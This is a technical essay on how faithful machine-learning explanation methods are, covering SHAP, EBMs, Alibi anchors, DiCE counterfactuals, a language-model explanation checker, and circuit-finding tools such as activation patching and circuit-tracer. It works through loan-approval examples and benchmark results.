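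Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, and considers one experiment decisive. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed produces the same model, and the perfect agreement is only that model agreeing with itself.

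Part of the gap may also come from SHAP. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these two methods can compute different quantities. When the study used LIME instead, on five datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The models also had to agree only on the predicted category, so one could be barely sure of a prediction while another was nearly certain. The study shows that models that agree on decisions don't necessarily agree on reasons, but its estimate of how much the type of model contributes is less certain, and it included no EBMs.

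These results complicate Rudin's argument. She expects a simple model to exist because many different models predict about equally well. For the same reason, any one simple model may be only one of several that differ in which features matter to their predictions.

### Truth about the model and truth about the world

An EBM's curve can show exactly how the model uses a feature and still be misleading about patients. Chang and colleagues trained an EBM to predict deaths among 24,508 intensive-care patients. One feature measured how well oxygen passed from the air into a patient's blood, and the predicted risk dropped sharply at a value of 332. Hospitals usually don't take this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflected a real pattern in the data, but it didn't mean that a patient who actually measured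 332 was safer.

The curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds. That is plausible, but when they replaced the real outcomes with ones generated from a smooth curve, the EBM still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so some of the dips may come from the algorithm. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable model, warns against treating that model's learned rules as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless experts in the field have checked them.

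Oh and Jin (2026) give a general argument for this caution in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes. Checks of reliability and faithfulness don't examine how the phenomenon being modeled works, so passing both can't justify a claim about its causes or mechanism.

The first example is a set of networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The explanations correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the left and right markers on the images. Performance fell by about half at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

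More testing doesn't always help. If sick patients lie on the table differently from healthy ones in every hospital where data can be collected, a model that detects posture will make the same predictions as one that detects disease, so tests can't distinguish them. To tell the models apart, someone has to find or create a case in which a sick patient lies like a healthy one, or the reverse. That requires knowledge about patients that neither the model nor its explanation provides.

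Oh and Jin wrote about opaque models, but their argument also applies to EBMs. Reading the model directly makes the explanation faithful to the model but does not close the gap between the model and the world. Oh and Jin also consider models forced to follow a known causal structure. An explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly, but only because the designers put that structure in. An EBM assumes even less, requiring only that effects add up, whether or not the features are causes.

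The argument is most convincing about mechanisms. A model that gave the right outcome for every input, including deliberately changed ones, would at least predict the effects of those changes correctly, but ordinary training data rarely include such changes. An EBM trained on past loans could show higher predicted repayment for applicants with better repayment histories, and Oh and Jin would accept this as a hypothesis worth testing if other evidence supported it. The lender would need an experiment or other evidence about borrowers to learn whether helping people improve their histories would make them more likely to repay.

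## Alibi and DiCE: rules and counterfactuals

Some explanations are claims about what the model will do, so anyone who can run the model can test them. Alibi, whose current versions need a paid licence for production use, produces if-then rules called anchors, under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. Both Alibi and DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) search for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change the model's decision. Anchors and counterfactuals don't divide credit for a prediction among the input features, so they avoid the disputes over how to do that. But an anchor can fail on inputs that the library didn't sample, and a counterfactual describes only one of many ways to change a decision.

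### Precision and coverage

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) set out to fix a weakness of their earlier method, LIME, whose explanations don't show which other inputs they apply to. In their example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad", but the same word counts against a film in "not good". The anchor for the first review is the pair "not" and "bad". When both words are present, the model almost always classifies the review as positive.

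The two numbers that describe an anchor both depend on a procedure for producing altered copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this procedure as closely related to LIME's.

precision = share of the altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original decision

coverage = share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule

The lender approved the applicant at (1, 0.8, 1), and approval requires a score of at least 1.2. To explain this decision, suppose the procedure keeps each unfixed feature's value with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it to zero.

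| Features fixed by the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
| x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

With repayment history (x3) fixed, the applicant loses the loan only if both income records disappear, which happens a quarter of the time. Also fixing either income record makes approval certain. The two resulting pairs have the same coverage, so chance or the search order determines which one the applicant sees. An applicant shown x2 and x3 correctly learns that these two values are enough for approval, but may wrongly conclude that x2 raised the score. These pairs are also the approval's abductive explanations, which hold for every input, not just sampled ones.

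### The search and its guarantee

With 20 features there are more than a million possible rules of this kind, so the program builds rules up from nothing:

1. Start with an empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each surviving rule by one condition, in every possible way.
3. Estimate the precision of the new rules by running the model on altered inputs that satisfy them.
4. Keep the most precise rules, ten of them in the original experiments.
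5. Among the rules that reach the target precision, remember the one with the largest coverage, and stop when no extension could beat it.

Step 3 is the expensive one. The program uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, designed for problems like choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It keeps a confidence range for the precision of each rule and draws more samples for the rules that are hardest to separate. The result comes with a statistical guarantee:

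P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set the target τ to 0.95 and the permitted risk of error δ to 0.05. This risk comes from luck in sampling. For one rule chosen in advance, 59 samples that all agreed with the original decision would be enough, because a rule with a true precision below 0.95 would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But a search compares many rules, and some will look good by luck, so Seldon's published code for Alibi widens the confidence ranges as the number of candidate rules and sampling rounds grows.

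For tables, Alibi divides numerical features into bins, which can make a rule less precise. Suppose the lender's data are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the bins are quarters. The rule "x1 and x3 are both above 0.75" then has a precision of only 0.93, because an applicant at 0.76 on both may score as little as 1.14. Adding "x2 is above 0.75" raises the precision to 0.98, but the rule then covers only one applicant in 64. Alibi's *Anchors* page warns that binning can make the target precision impossible to reach. The library then returns a rule that falls below the target, so users need to check the reported precision.

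### How well anchors hold up

The guarantee covers only the altered inputs that the procedure produces. If the procedure deletes each of the lender's unfixed features with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, fixing repayment history alone has a precision of 0.96 and becomes the anchor. Whether an applicant reads that a perfect repayment history is enough therefore depends on the deletion probability, even though the model is the same. For text and images, the corresponding probability is a setting, which Alibi puts at 0.5 in its examples.

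Someone with no recorded income and a perfect repayment history would satisfy the shorter rule but score 0.5 and be refused. Any anchor for that refusal would contradict the shorter rule, since both would apply to the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely in practice. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on income, rearrest and loan data with four kinds of model, and found overlapping anchors with opposite predictions in every case.

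*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that an anchor with less than perfect precision is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can make exceptions for whichever inputs the user cares about and still agree with the rule 95% of the time. An anchor with perfect precision is informative, and so is an imperfect one if the user knows the tree is shallow. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that anchors usually mislead people.

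Ribeiro and colleagues' own tests were more encouraging. They computed anchors on one part of each dataset and applied them to another. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across nine combinations of data and model, and fell below 95% in only two. Coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6% of cases.

In one study, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course saw one explanation and then predicted the model's decisions on new cases, answering only when very confident. On the income data, 100% of their predictions were right after an anchor and 68.3% after a LIME explanation, but they answered 43% of cases after an anchor, compared with 89% after LIME. On the rearrest data, the two methods were about equal. After a second explanation on the income data, predictions were slightly more accurate with LIME (89.9%) than with anchors (87.4%). These results are better evidence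 of faithfulness than approval ratings would be, because the predictions were scored against the model's actual decisions.

Anchors become long near a decision boundary. One person in the income data had a 57% predicted chance of a high salary, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. It was precise but would apply to hardly anyone else.

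High precision can also be uninformative if the model nearly always makes the same decision. Darias and colleagues obtained an anchor for a patient whom a model had classified as free of cervical cancer. The anchor's conditions were age 31 or under and no sexually transmitted diseases, and it had a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.69. But the two models' own precision and recall imply that both classified roughly 95% of all patients as free of cervical cancer, so a rule with no conditions would have been nearly as precise.

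### How counterfactual search works

A counterfactual search has to balance several aims. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, set out the usual ones:

- Validity: the model must give the changed input a different decision.
- Closeness: the changed input should differ little from the original. A changed category counts as 1, and a changed number counts in units of that feature's typical spread.
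- Diversity: several counterfactuals for one input should differ from each other.
- Plausibility: the changed input should look like a real case.

They treat validity as a requirement and score a set of counterfactuals by

w1 · diversity − w2 · average distance from the original

with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, following DiCE. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j). For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, this equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1, and close to 1 if they are far apart. An older method, by Wachter and colleagues, instead treats validity as a penalty. As *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes it, the search minimizes the failure to reach the desired output plus a penalty for distance,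 so it can end on an input that doesn't change the decision.

DiCE can search for counterfactuals by random sampling, by a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates, or by looking up the nearest real cases with a tree-shaped index. Alibi's methods emphasize plausibility more. One steers the changes towards a prototype, a typical case of the desired class. Another checks candidates with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary data and reproduces unusual inputs poorly.

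Users can also forbid changes to some features or limit their range. Suppose an applicant at (0.6, 0.5, 0.8) scores 1.0 and the lender refuses the loan. Raising the first income record to 0.8 would get the loan approved. If the user forbids changes to income, there is no counterfactual, because even a perfect repayment history would raise the score to only 1.1.

For the original applicant at (1, 0.8, 1), the counterfactuals depend heavily on how closeness is measured. If the only possible change is to delete one feature, the only counterfactual is the applicant without x3. If values can fall gradually, there are many more. Each row below is exactly at the threshold, so the model refuses the applicant if all the changed values fall slightly further.

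| Changed applicant | Features changed | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0.4) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| (0.75, 0.75, 0.9) | 3 | 0.4 |

A search that changes as few features as possible returns the first row, which makes repayment history look decisive. A search that minimizes the total change could return any of the other rows or any of the infinitely many mixtures of them. One of these, (0.7, 0.7, 1), involves only income.

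### Measured validity and realism

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) used DiCE to explain 3,755 predictions by tree-based models and 3,755 by small neural networks, on 21 datasets. Running the models confirmed that all but one of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the prediction; the exception was for a tree-based model. Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded in 92% of cases for the tree-based models and 89% for the neural networks.

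*FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reported a far worse result for DiCE. Only a third of DiCE's counterfactuals changed the diagnosis, while all of those from two other existing methods did. DiCE still scored slightly better on closeness than the study's own method, because a failed counterfactual may have changed almost nothing. Closeness scores therefore mean little unless they exclude the failures. The difference between the two studies' results is also a good reason to check every counterfactual instead of trusting a library's average.

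*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, and no method was best at everything. Among methods that explain single predictions, DiCE changed the smallest share of features, but its counterfactuals were less typical of the data than those of methods designed for plausibility. The prototype method that Alibi includes also changed few features, but it was the slowest of these methods, averaging 474 seconds against 12 for the fastest. *DiCoFlex* (2025) reports counterfactuals that are more diverse and mostly more plausible than DiCE's but change more categories.

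Asael and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals were realistic by using rules that hold throughout a dataset, such as "no Manhattan home has more than four bedrooms". Across four datasets, between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. Their method repaired DiCE's counterfactuals until none broke a rule. On most datasets, this worsened closeness by less than 10% and diversity by about 3%.

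These figures may overstate the problem, because a rule that holds in a dataset need not hold outside it. In one example, DiCE enlarged a one-bedroom flat to 1,750 square feet. This broke a rule because the data included a two-bedroom flat of 1,400 square feet, but large one-bedroom flats do exist. An unrealistic counterfactual can also be fully faithful to the model. If the model values a ten-bedroom Manhattan flat at over a million dollars, reporting that describes the model accurately, even though it doesn't help the owner.

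### What running the model confirms

A valid counterfactual shows only that the model gives a particular input a particular decision. This is true whatever reference values or surrogate are chosen. Running the model once confirms it, but doesn't confirm the further conclusions readers usually draw.

People shown a counterfactual may assume that every change in it was necessary. The lender's model refuses an applicant at (1, 0.5, 0.3), but only because of the lower repayment history. Lowering the second income record has no effect on the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues found that such unnecessary changes are common. For each of DiCE's counterfactuals, they looked for a set of features that guaranteed the new decision. In 22.6% of cases for tree-based models and 9.2% for neural networks, the set left out at least one feature that DiCE had changed, so undoing that change would not have affected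 the decision.

Readers may also mistake one counterfactual for the only explanation, or the best one, when others are equally close. For the tree-based models, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed as few features as possible, counting all values between the same two thresholds as one value. In the 3,327 searches that finished within five minutes, the number of equally close counterfactuals ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. Another 428 searches ran out of time.

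With so many ties, two random searches can easily return different answers that are both true. Repeating the search shows a user how much the output varies. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for DiCE, LIME and SHAP depended little on the number of runs, although five runs were too few on one dataset.

Asking for several counterfactuals at once gives more information than asking for one. For a patient classified as having cancer, Darias and colleagues let DiCE change only four features. All three counterfactuals reduced the patient's years of smoking from 37, but the new value was 5.3, 8.6 or 24.7 depending on what else changed. So 24.7 years is not a threshold that applies by itself.

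Ignatiev and colleagues' own method finds a counterfactual set of changes, then uses logic to determine which other features must stay as they are to guarantee the new decision. For the lender's applicant, one such result is that a repayment history of 0.3 leads to refusal whatever the income records show, because even a perfect income then gives only 1.15. The method took an average of 2.1 seconds per prediction for the tree-based models and 0.3 seconds for the neural networks, but the networks were tiny, with at most 1,121 fitted parameters.

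### Language models that test their own explanations

Some systems now use a language model to choose explanation tools, run them and describe the results in plain words. The text is fluent even when the tools are wrong. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called FAX. The language model writes a draft, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones, using up to three tool calls for each. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those that remain unclear.

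These tests can use only tools that Kim and colleagues call "inherently faithful", meaning that running the model settles whether the tool's central claim is true. A tool that edits an input and reports the model's new decision qualifies, and so does a counterfactual that the model has confirmed. SHAP doesn't, because no single run of the model can show that the share it assigns to a feature is right. FAX still uses SHAP to suggest claims.

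Their benchmark uses Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and three trained players: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. It poses 41 questions, such as why a player made a pickaxe instead of a sword. To score an explanation, the same language model that FAX uses derives five predictions from it about what the player would do in edited situations. The program then runs the player in those situations and counts how many predictions were right.

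| System | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Tools' raw output in a dashboard | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FAX without the tests | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| FAX with general reflection instead of tests | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The comparison with general reflection is the most useful because both versions started from the same drafts and had a chance to revise them. When Kim and colleagues scored the two side by side, FAX was ahead by 0.22 and did better on 34 of the 41 questions. Making a language model run the player measurably improved its explanations, while asking it to reconsider them did not.

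FAX scored 0.46, so more than half of the predictions were still wrong. The scoring may also favour FAX, since it tests explanations by editing situations, much as FAX does when checking its drafts. Explanations that make a few simple claims may also get easier tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that no people took part and that they didn't give the other systems the same number of extra runs.

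On three familiar datasets about diabetes, reoffending and credit, where guessing would score 0.5, the language model without tools scored 0.74 and FAX scored 0.70. When Kim and colleagues retrained each model without its most important feature, FAX scored 0.71, while the language model without tools fell to 0.60 according to their results table, or 0.68 according to their text. The language model had apparently used general knowledge to guess how the original models behaved, so a high score on a well-known dataset may show only that the explainer knows the subject.

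Kim and colleagues admit that the claims they can test by running the model are usually narrow, such as what happens after one particular edit, whereas SHAP can summarize broad patterns but may be wrong. Testing also increased FAX's use of tokens, or pieces of text, from 14,900 to about 38,700 per question.

A narrow test can reject a true claim. Suppose a draft includes the claim that income matters to the lender's approval, and the language model checks this by deleting the first income record. The approval stands, so the claim counts as refuted under FAX's rules. Deleting both records would have led to a refusal, but FAX finds this only if the language model chooses that test.

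## TransformerLens, nnsight and circuit-tracer: explanations from a language model's internals

Running a model on edited inputs shows what it outputs, but not how it computes the output. TransformerLens, nnsight and circuit-tracer let researchers read and change the numbers inside a language model while it runs, so they can test claims about the steps of a calculation as well as its result. As with removing input features, though, the outcome depends on what replaces the removed part.

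### What the libraries read and change

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In most current models, a layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's list separately. The heads and MLPs add their results to the lists. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.

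Activations are the numbers that these parts produce for a particular text, while the model's weights are the same for every text. TransformerLens lets users store any activation, or edit, remove or replace it during a run. With nnsight, users write the change as code, and the library turns it into an "intervention graph" that runs interleaved with the model's computation. The group behind nnsight also runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), whose servers let researchers experiment on models too large for their own machines.

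TransformerLens used to rebuild every supported model in its own code. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes any difference between the rebuilt model and the original as a hidden source of bugs. An explanation could therefore be faithful to the copy but not to the original. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, instead attaches to the standard code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It also no longer simplifies the weights by default, so the same experiment can give different activations in versions 2 and 3 unless the user turns on a compatibility mode.

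### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching measures what one part of a model contributes by giving it the value it would have had on a different text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use a much-studied task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name:

1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Record how far the logit for "Mary" exceeds the logit for "John".
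2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt with the same structure but different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and store the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one attention head's output with its value from step 2.
4. Record how much the gap between the two logits changes.
5. Restore the head and repeat with the next one.

If the gap falls from 3.0 to 1.8, the head accounts for 1.2 of it when every other part works normally. The corrupted prompt changes the names but keeps the sentence structure, so the patch removes information about who is who and preserves information about grammar. Replacing the head's output with zeros would remove both, and could also put the model in a state that no text produces.

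Patching every connection in a large model separately takes too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient:

estimated change = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · slope of the logit gap

The estimate can be poor where the slope changes. For example, when the lender's first income record is deleted, the gradient gives an estimated drop of 1.0, but the actual drop is 0.2. Averaging the slope over several steps between the two values, as integrated gradients does, brings the estimate close to 0.2.

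### Circuits and their faithfulness

A circuit is a small part of the network that supposedly carries out a task. Researchers describe it as a graph, whose nodes are heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections between them. To test a circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance is left:

faithfulness = logit gap with only the circuit intact / logit gap of the full model

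If the full model's gap is 3.0 and the circuit keeps 2.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%. This measure is close to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency measure, but it applies to parts of the model instead of words. The score can exceed 100% because some parts outside the circuit may make the right answer less likely.

A common variant first subtracts from both values the gap that remains when every part is ablated. If that gap is 0.5, the score becomes (2.4 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 76%.

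Kevin Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit, for the name task in GPT-2 Small, and reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways:

| Change in the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher; the median is well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Use values from one corrupted prompt instead of an average over many | Lower, clearly so when ablating whole heads |
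| Ablate at every token instead of only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over a larger set of corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular tokens, and the test that best matches this description gave a score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think such a score would have made Wang's group less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

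The last row of the table matters because large errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an average. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% on the averages. But it keeps 75% of the gap on one prompt and 200% on the other, an average of 137.5%. For the real circuit, scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

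Other circuits score far from 100% even on average. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 348% for a circuit in the small model Pythia, and 7% and 23% for two circuits in Google's Gemma. Including more features moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 100%.

Miller and colleagues also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, for which the correct circuit should be clear. One program calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the compiled transformer carries only each character's position. Patching this connection from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every text, but setting it to zero removes the position information. So whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method.

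An earlier study treated the circuit found by zeroing as the correct one and concluded that three search algorithms failed to recover it fully. But all three used or approximated patching, and when Miller and colleagues compared their results with the circuit that patching requires, all three had found it perfectly. They conclude that a task defines a circuit only together with a choice of ablation. In the name task, the circuit for zeroing has to include the decision to output a name at all, while the circuit for averaging over similar sentences only has to pick the right name.

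### Backup components

Patching one component at a time can miss one that matters, because another may compensate for it. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads in GPT-2 that copy the correct name into the answer, other heads that normally contributed little began copying it.

The lender's second income record, x2, is a backup of this kind. We can treat the three inputs as parts of a network and set removed parts to zero. For the applicant at (1, 0.8, 1), a circuit of x1 and x3 gives the full model's score of 1.5, so its faithfulness is 100% even though it omits the backup. The omission shows only when someone removes x1 from both the circuit and the full model. The full model then gives 1.3, while the circuit gives 0.5.

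The problem is worse for an applicant at (1, 1, 1). Removing either income record alone doesn't change the score, so a search that ranks parts by their individual effects would discard both. The remaining circuit, x3, produces only a third of the score.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a common test for methods of this kind. It uses the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, where B stands for billions of weights. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

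The first of MIB's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. Since larger circuits usually keep more of the model's behaviour, the benchmark tests each method at sizes from 0.1% of the connections upwards and computes two averages over size:

CPR = average of faithfulness

CMD = average of |1 − faithfulness|

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds parts that help the model answer correctly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when circuits behave more like the full model, so it is the better measure of faithfulness. A series of circuits that all scored 200% would have an excellent CPR of 2 but a poor CMD of 1.

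The table gives CMD for three combinations of task and model. The last column shows how often a method ranks a connection inside a known circuit above one outside it, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. The bottom two rows are later results.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 (0 is best) | Names, Qwen (0 is best) | Multiple choice, Qwen (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
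|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| With slopes averaged over changes to the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| With slopes averaged over changes to activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask over all connections | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
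| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combination of four methods (later) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering of unstable connections (later) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |

Attribution patching with slopes averaged over changes to the input did best overall on the two metrics. Exact patching often did worse than its own approximations, and worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on too few examples. They also point out that the effects of ablating connections one by one may not predict the effect of ablating many together, which is the problem backups create. The learned mask considers many connections at once, but it didn't come first either.

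Circuits found by patching from corrupted prompts score higher on MIB than those found with average values. This is expected from Miller and colleagues' results, because MIB also scores circuits by patching from corrupted prompts. The higher scores therefore don't show that patching is the better definition.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on eight circuit-finding methods that three other teams submitted to the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods. Another repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed between positive and negative. Both approaches matched or beat the earlier leaders in many cases, but Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. On multiple choice in Llama, the second team's method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching.

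The combined method also had the highest CPR for names in GPT-2, at 2.43. Its CMD of 0.03 must come from different circuits, because circuits that average 243% of the full model's behaviour are far from matching it.

### Looking for a concept inside the model

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular concept, such as the carry in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has correctly located the carry, copying what the model stores there from its run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

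The table shows results for Llama, averaged over its layers. "Position" is where the right answer appears in a multiple-choice list, and "country", from an extra task called RAVEL, is the country of a city named in the prompt. Sparse autoencoders, in the fourth row, learn a new set of features from the model's activations.

| Where the method looks for the concept | Carry | Position | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
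| Directions trained on the concept (DAS) | 54 | 77 | 58 |
| Selected single neurons | 47 | 66 | 53 |
| Selected principal components | 37 | 53 | 48 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 38 | 58 | 50 |
| All activations at that place | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step (later) | 53 | – | 70 |
| DAS with a small neural network (later) | – | 81 | 70 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) had an advantage because it was the only method that used the concept to learn its features. Even so, Mueller and colleagues saw only faint signs of a carry in Llama and none in Gemma. The models may not add the way people do, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods can't represent.

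The later non-linear methods raised the score for country from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any concept, including ones the model doesn't have, because the method can learn to compute them. A high score then measures faithfulness to the model and method combined, and the swaps alone can't show how much of the score comes from the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

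Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the general form:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂z + b₂

h is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and f prevents negative values. The list z is often 32 or more times as long as h. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping most of z at zero. To find out what a feature stands for, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly. SAELens is a library for training and analysing sparse autoencoders, and TransformerLens handed its own code for them over to SAELens.

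A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it reads. A transcoder has the same form but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the model's calculation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion weights and reported that they were at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, which makes the circuits smaller but the training harder.

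### How circuit-tracer builds an attribution graph

circuit-tracer uses transcoders to explain one prediction at a time. Its method comes from Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic:

1. Run the model on a prompt and replace each MLP with its transcoder, plus an error term for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the scaling factors at their values for this prompt.
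3. Choose the outputs to explain. By default, these are the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.
4. Calculate the direct effect of every input token, active feature and error term on each later feature and output.
5. Remove the weakest nodes and edges, then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

After step 2, every feature's input is a weighted sum of what came before, so the effects in step 4 are exact. If a "Dallas" feature has a value of 2 and each unit adds 0.7 to the input of a "Texas" feature, the edge between them has a weight of 1.4.

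The replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt because the error terms correct every mistake, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features, rather than starting at error terms. A score of 0.7 would mean that 30% of the influence comes from error terms, which nobody has interpreted.

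A bug can distort this measure. In January 2026, version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer corrected error terms that had been too large for some Llama and Gemma 3 graphs, according to Decode Research's *Releases*. The affected graphs made the transcoders look worse than they were.

The frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced an extension by the research group OpenMOSS that adds features for attention and traces why they attend from one position to another. In April 2026, their website Neuronpedia offered it for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

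### Testing a graph on the original model

An attribution graph is a hypothesis, and researchers can test it by changing features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. They also found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland.

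They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from Austin, with a probability of 44%, to Sacramento, with 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. In a second test, they reversed the features for Spanish in a sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model continued it in English.

The change to Sacramento is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model gives, since general disruption would be unlikely to produce that particular city. But factors of −4 and 10 probably take the features far outside their normal range, so the test is weaker evidence of how much the model relies on them in ordinary use, or of whether it also has another route from Dallas to Austin. Applying the same factors to unrelated features would give a useful comparison.

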